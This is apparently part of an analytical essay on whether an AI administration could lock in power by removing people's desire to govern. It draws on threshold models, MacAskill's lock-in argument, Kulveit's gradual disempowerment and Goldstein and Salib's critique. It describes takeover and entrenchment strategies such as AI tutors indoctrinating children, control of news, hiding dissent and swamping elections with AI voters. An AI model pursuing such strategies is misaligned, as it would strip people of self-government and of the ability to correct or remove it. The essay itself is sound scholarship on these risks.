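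People also behave less predictably than Granovetter's model assumes. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, Macy and Evtushenko (2020) simulated crowds whose members sometimes joined before the crowd reached their threshold, or held back after it did. On average, the simulated members went against their thresholds about 3 per cent of the time.

In one test, Macy and Evtushenko drew crowds of 100 at random from a population with an average threshold of 25. When people followed their thresholds exactly, only a quarter of the crowds reached nearly full participation. When their behavior was slightly random, the crowds reliably reached it within about 25 rounds. Crowds of 1,000 with proportionally higher thresholds took about ten rounds, because larger crowds offer more chances for someone to deviate from their threshold at the right moment. Crowds of ten remained unpredictable.

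Randomness helped less in crowds like Granovetter's, where thresholds were spread evenly from 0 to 99 except for a single gap. On average, about half of each crowd joined in, with or without randomness.

These are only simulations, and they don't account for the administration arresting the first person who acts out of character before anyone else notices. Even so, the results suggest that a ruler of eight billion people would be taking a risk by relying for centuries on nobody daring to follow the first person's example. Keeping people in small groups that can't see each other would be safer for the ruler.

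### Children, tutors and fixed preferences

Most of the effect of one conversation with AI fades within a year, whereas the effects of schooling under a dictatorship can last for decades. Growing up with an AI tutor would be more like the schooling, since a child might learn to read, count and argue from the same tutor. Unlike a textbook, which is the same for everybody, the tutor could notice that a child was unconvinced by the case for machine rule and answer her doubts that afternoon.

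Tutors could also prevent the gradual loss that occurs when parents hand down a belief. Suppose 95 per cent of children whose parents hold a belief adopt it, and nobody returns to it once their family has lost it. About 60 per cent of people would still hold the belief after ten generations, and 36 per cent after twenty. If a tutor taught each generation from the original lessons, losses wouldn't accumulate, and 95 per cent of every generation would hold the belief. In a population of eight billion, that would leave 400 million people who don't hold it.

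Nobody has raised a generation this way, and children also learn from each other. Most of the first children born into the Unification Church left it. A tutor good enough to teach children to think independently would also give them the means to question the tutor. Past rulers had to take that risk because they needed doctors and engineers, but machines might not need educated people.

The philosopher William MacAskill describes how people might make even a brief change permanent. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), he suggests that people may one day be able to choose their beliefs and preferences precisely, by altering their brains or, if they are digital minds, their code. A religious zealot might choose unshakeable certainty, and social pressure might lead others to rule out views their community abhors. People could also protect some preferences from later change. Someone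 who chose to obey a teacher, for example, could choose to keep wanting to obey.

With such technology, a persuasive effect that lasted only ten months would be enough if the voter fixed her new preference before it faded. But a supporter of the recall could use the same technology to make sure nobody ever talked her out of her position. If a few million people did so, the administration could never win them over. Today people can change their own preferences only by clumsy means, such as finding new friends, reading different things or taking drugs.

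MacAskill also expects that rulers could eventually choose the preferences of people not yet born. A dictator with that ability would not need to watch the population, because people designed to support the regime would never rebel. This would go well beyond persuasion, but it would make premise 3 far more likely to hold than any lesson could.

### Lock-in and its critics

*AGI and Lock-in*, a paper by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman that MacAskill summarises, argues in detail that a set of rules could last indefinitely. Its argument relies on artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do any intellectual work a human can. In its scenario, a dominant power writes a constitution, builds an AGI whose goal is to enforce it, and gives that AGI control over machine soldiers and police. The power also stores copies of the original AGI in several places. Because the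 working systems may change as they learn, it reloads the original from time to time to check that they still have the same goals. MacAskill compares this to conjuring up the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to ask them what the American constitution means.

The economist Robin Hanson doubts that a ruler who can't die will have stable values. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (Overcoming Bias), he points out that firms, cities, nations and software can last indefinitely but often change their values greatly. Storing a copy of the original AGI partly answers this objection, because the copy doesn't change. But the copy would have to judge situations that its makers never imagined, and the working systems would have to keep accepting its judgments.

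Other critics question how any institution could become powerful enough to try this. *Liberalism Forever* (Goldstein and Salib, 2026) notes that *AGI and Lock-in* assumes a single institution with uncontested military and economic dominance, and that no such institution has ever existed. Goldstein and Salib see no obvious way for one to emerge from democracies, which have elections and separate branches of government partly to prevent it. MacAskill thinks a single dominant power is reasonably likely in the decades after AGI arrives. He also thinks history's constant upheaval is a poor guide to what comes next, since a roulette ball also moves unpredictably until it settles into a slot.

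Caplan (Econlib, 2008) gave a 5 per cent chance that a world totalitarian government will emerge within the next thousand years and last for at least a thousand years, though he acknowledged that this involved guesswork. 80,000 Hours thinks that a totalitarian regime would struggle both to dominate much of the world and to eliminate external rivals, internal resistance and social change. We can learn little about human desires from these judgments, because a totalitarian government could last a thousand years even if everybody hated it.

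Locking in a government seems easier than locking in what its citizens want. Rulers could store copies of an AGI that enforces their rule and compare later versions with the original, but they have no way to do the same with human desires.

### One ruler or many

Totalitarian regimes have had particular trouble outlasting their founders. In an earlier Econlib post (2005), Caplan explained why they can't easily solve this by isolating themselves. Contact with freer countries demoralises potential successors, but a regime that cuts it off falls dangerously behind its rivals. A single AI administration would avoid both problems, because it would need no human successor and would have no rivals.

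Refusing to listen can be a disadvantage in a world of many competing powers. Goldstein and Salib illustrate this with a moral visionary who avoids unwelcome arguments by retreating to the desert, where he may die without followers. An evangelist wins followers but risks changing his own mind whenever he talks to someone. Societies that isolate themselves may likewise fall behind more open ones. But this disadvantage exists only if a society's success still depends on its people's ideas. A country whose machines did all the work might be able to keep its citizens ignorant without falling behind.

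Competing AI systems might also argue about which of them should govern without any of them ever suggesting that people should. Rival soft drink makers similarly criticise each other's products but have little reason to recommend tap water.

People would have a better chance of ruling if one of the competing AI systems needed their help. Goldstein and Salib draw on a theory by the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson about why rich elites gave poorer people the vote. When revolution threatened, the elites could promise to share their wealth, but nobody would trust them to keep sharing it once the danger had passed. Giving people the vote made the promise credible because the vote was hard to take back. A weaker AI system might offer people real power for the same reason, but only if they could help it against a stronger one.

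### Culture that nobody steers

People could also lose the wish for power without anyone persuading them to. Kulveit and colleagues worry that culture could stop serving human interests as AI systems produce more of it, mostly for people but partly for each other, and choose more of what people see. In the past, a song or custom survived only if people took it up and passed it on, so harmful ideas often died out along with their followers. For example, if stories about citizens governing themselves held people's attention slightly less well than other stories, AI systems might show them less often, and after fifty years few people might have heard one.

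Such drift would reach almost everybody without arousing suspicion, because nobody would be trying to persuade them. But because the drift would be undirected, a culture that had lost interest in self-government could regain that interest by accident. The loss of interest would be more likely to last if firms or governments benefited from people's passivity.

Goldstein and Salib think that Kulveit and colleagues underestimate voters. People don't want to starve, so democracies will probably tax AI production and share out the money. People would then remain the economy's main customers, and their tastes would continue to shape what it produced.

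Kulveit and colleagues expect states that live mainly on taxes from AI profits to have "little incentive to ensure citizens' representation". Goldstein and Salib reply that this theory comes from research on states that live on income from abroad, such as the Gulf oil exporters. If citizens owned the AI systems, they could refuse to pay taxes or threaten to stop production. Norway also has great oil wealth, but its government still answers to voters.

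Goldstein and Salib's reply answers the economic worry better than the cultural one. Customers can make an economy serve their tastes, but AI-made culture may have given them some of those tastes. Citizens who could stop production would also have to want to. Goldstein and Salib also value elections as a way to correct mistakes, because voters only need to notice that things are going badly and remove whoever is in charge, even if they don't know the best policy. But voters who no longer minded being powerless wouldn't see their lack of power as a mistake to correct.

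*Why do we need social singularity* (2026) criticises accounts of gradual disempowerment, including Kulveit's, for assuming that AI advances without interruption while people lose power. If that loss of power damaged the institutions that AI development depends on, progress might stall before disempowerment was complete.

### If the rulers have overwhelming force

Removing people's wish for power adds little to the security of rulers who can already crush any revolt. Rulers who can't would need the change to work on nearly everyone whose resistance could matter, and no known method does that.

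It is hard to say which situation is more likely. Goldstein and Salib point out that new technology could help a state detect every possible rebellion, but might also give ordinary citizens weapons that rulers would have to fear.

Rulers with overwhelming force might still want contented subjects as a precaution. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that their machines will break down in the next century, and that people would then take power back if they still wanted it. If there is a 90 per cent chance that the rulers have removed that wish, the chance of losing power falls from 10 per cent to 1 per cent.

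That calculation assumes that the two safeguards fail independently, and they may not. If people stopped wanting power only because it seemed out of reach, they might want it again on the day the machines broke down. Contentment would work as a backup only if it didn't depend on hopelessness, so the rulers would be much safer with people who had never learned to want power than with people who had given up on it.

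A human dictator needs soldiers and officials to obey, but can usually keep power by satisfying a fairly small group. An AI system that could not yet replace those people might likewise concentrate on persuading them and largely ignore everyone else. Once it could replace them, their wishes would matter no more than other people's.

### When the wish decides the outcome

Changed desires matter most when rulers would step down if people asked them to. Suppose the charter lets voters remove the AI administration by a simple majority every four years, and the administration will obey the result. To stay in power without force, it would need to persuade only half the voters, rather than 99.9 per cent of the population, and ordinary campaigning might be enough to do that.

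But the incumbent would have to win every vote. If it had a 1 per cent chance of losing each one, its chance of still being in office after a hundred votes, or 400 years, would be about 37 per cent (0.99¹⁰⁰). Any unusual event, such as a failed harvest or a popular rival, could cause the one defeat people needed to take power back.

The administration could use each term to reduce its chance of losing the next vote, perhaps by controlling schools and news, or by governing so well that fewer people wanted a change. MacAskill calls a similar process "lock-in escape velocity". In his example, rulers who are secure for ten years use that time to secure another twenty, and then another forty. If the administration began with a 10 per cent chance of losing and halved this risk after every vote, its chance of never losing would be about 81 per cent.

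The administration might also add voters instead of changing anyone's mind. Goldstein and Salib warn that if every AI system had a vote, whoever could afford the most computing power could win elections. Suppose three billion people vote to remove the administration and two billion vote to keep it. Just over a billion AI voters could reverse the result, even though no human's desires had changed. Goldstein and Salib propose denying the vote to AI systems that only carry out someone else's wishes, or capping the AI share of the total vote.

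Unlike a vote, a strike by people who owned AI systems could succeed without a majority if the systems they shut down produced enough of the government's income. To prevent one, the administration would have to keep a large minority content, not just win half the votes, but it could also try to buy off the largest owners.

### Where sceptics and worriers disagree

The most defensible sceptical view is that persuasion could work, but not on everybody. AI could win elections for its rulers, become part of people's daily lives and bring up children who liked being governed by machines. But those who still wanted power could win others over when the administration made a serious mistake, which it probably would over centuries.

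The most defensible version of the worry is that a single AI system running the schools, the news and people's assistants could keep people from seeking power back without superhuman persuasion. It could govern fairly well, weaken the wish for power a little in most people and hide how many still felt it. Their grandchildren might never hear a good argument for taking power back.

These views differ most over premise 4, whether any influence would remain that could undo the change. Most of the evidence for resilience comes from people who could learn about another way of life, such as the prisoners who returned from Korea, the young people who left Moon's church, and the East Germans who watched Western television. In a world with no such alternative, sceptics would have to argue that the experience of being ruled would itself revive people's wish for power. The worried side still has to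 explain how one system could gain and permanently keep more control over what people hear than any government has had.
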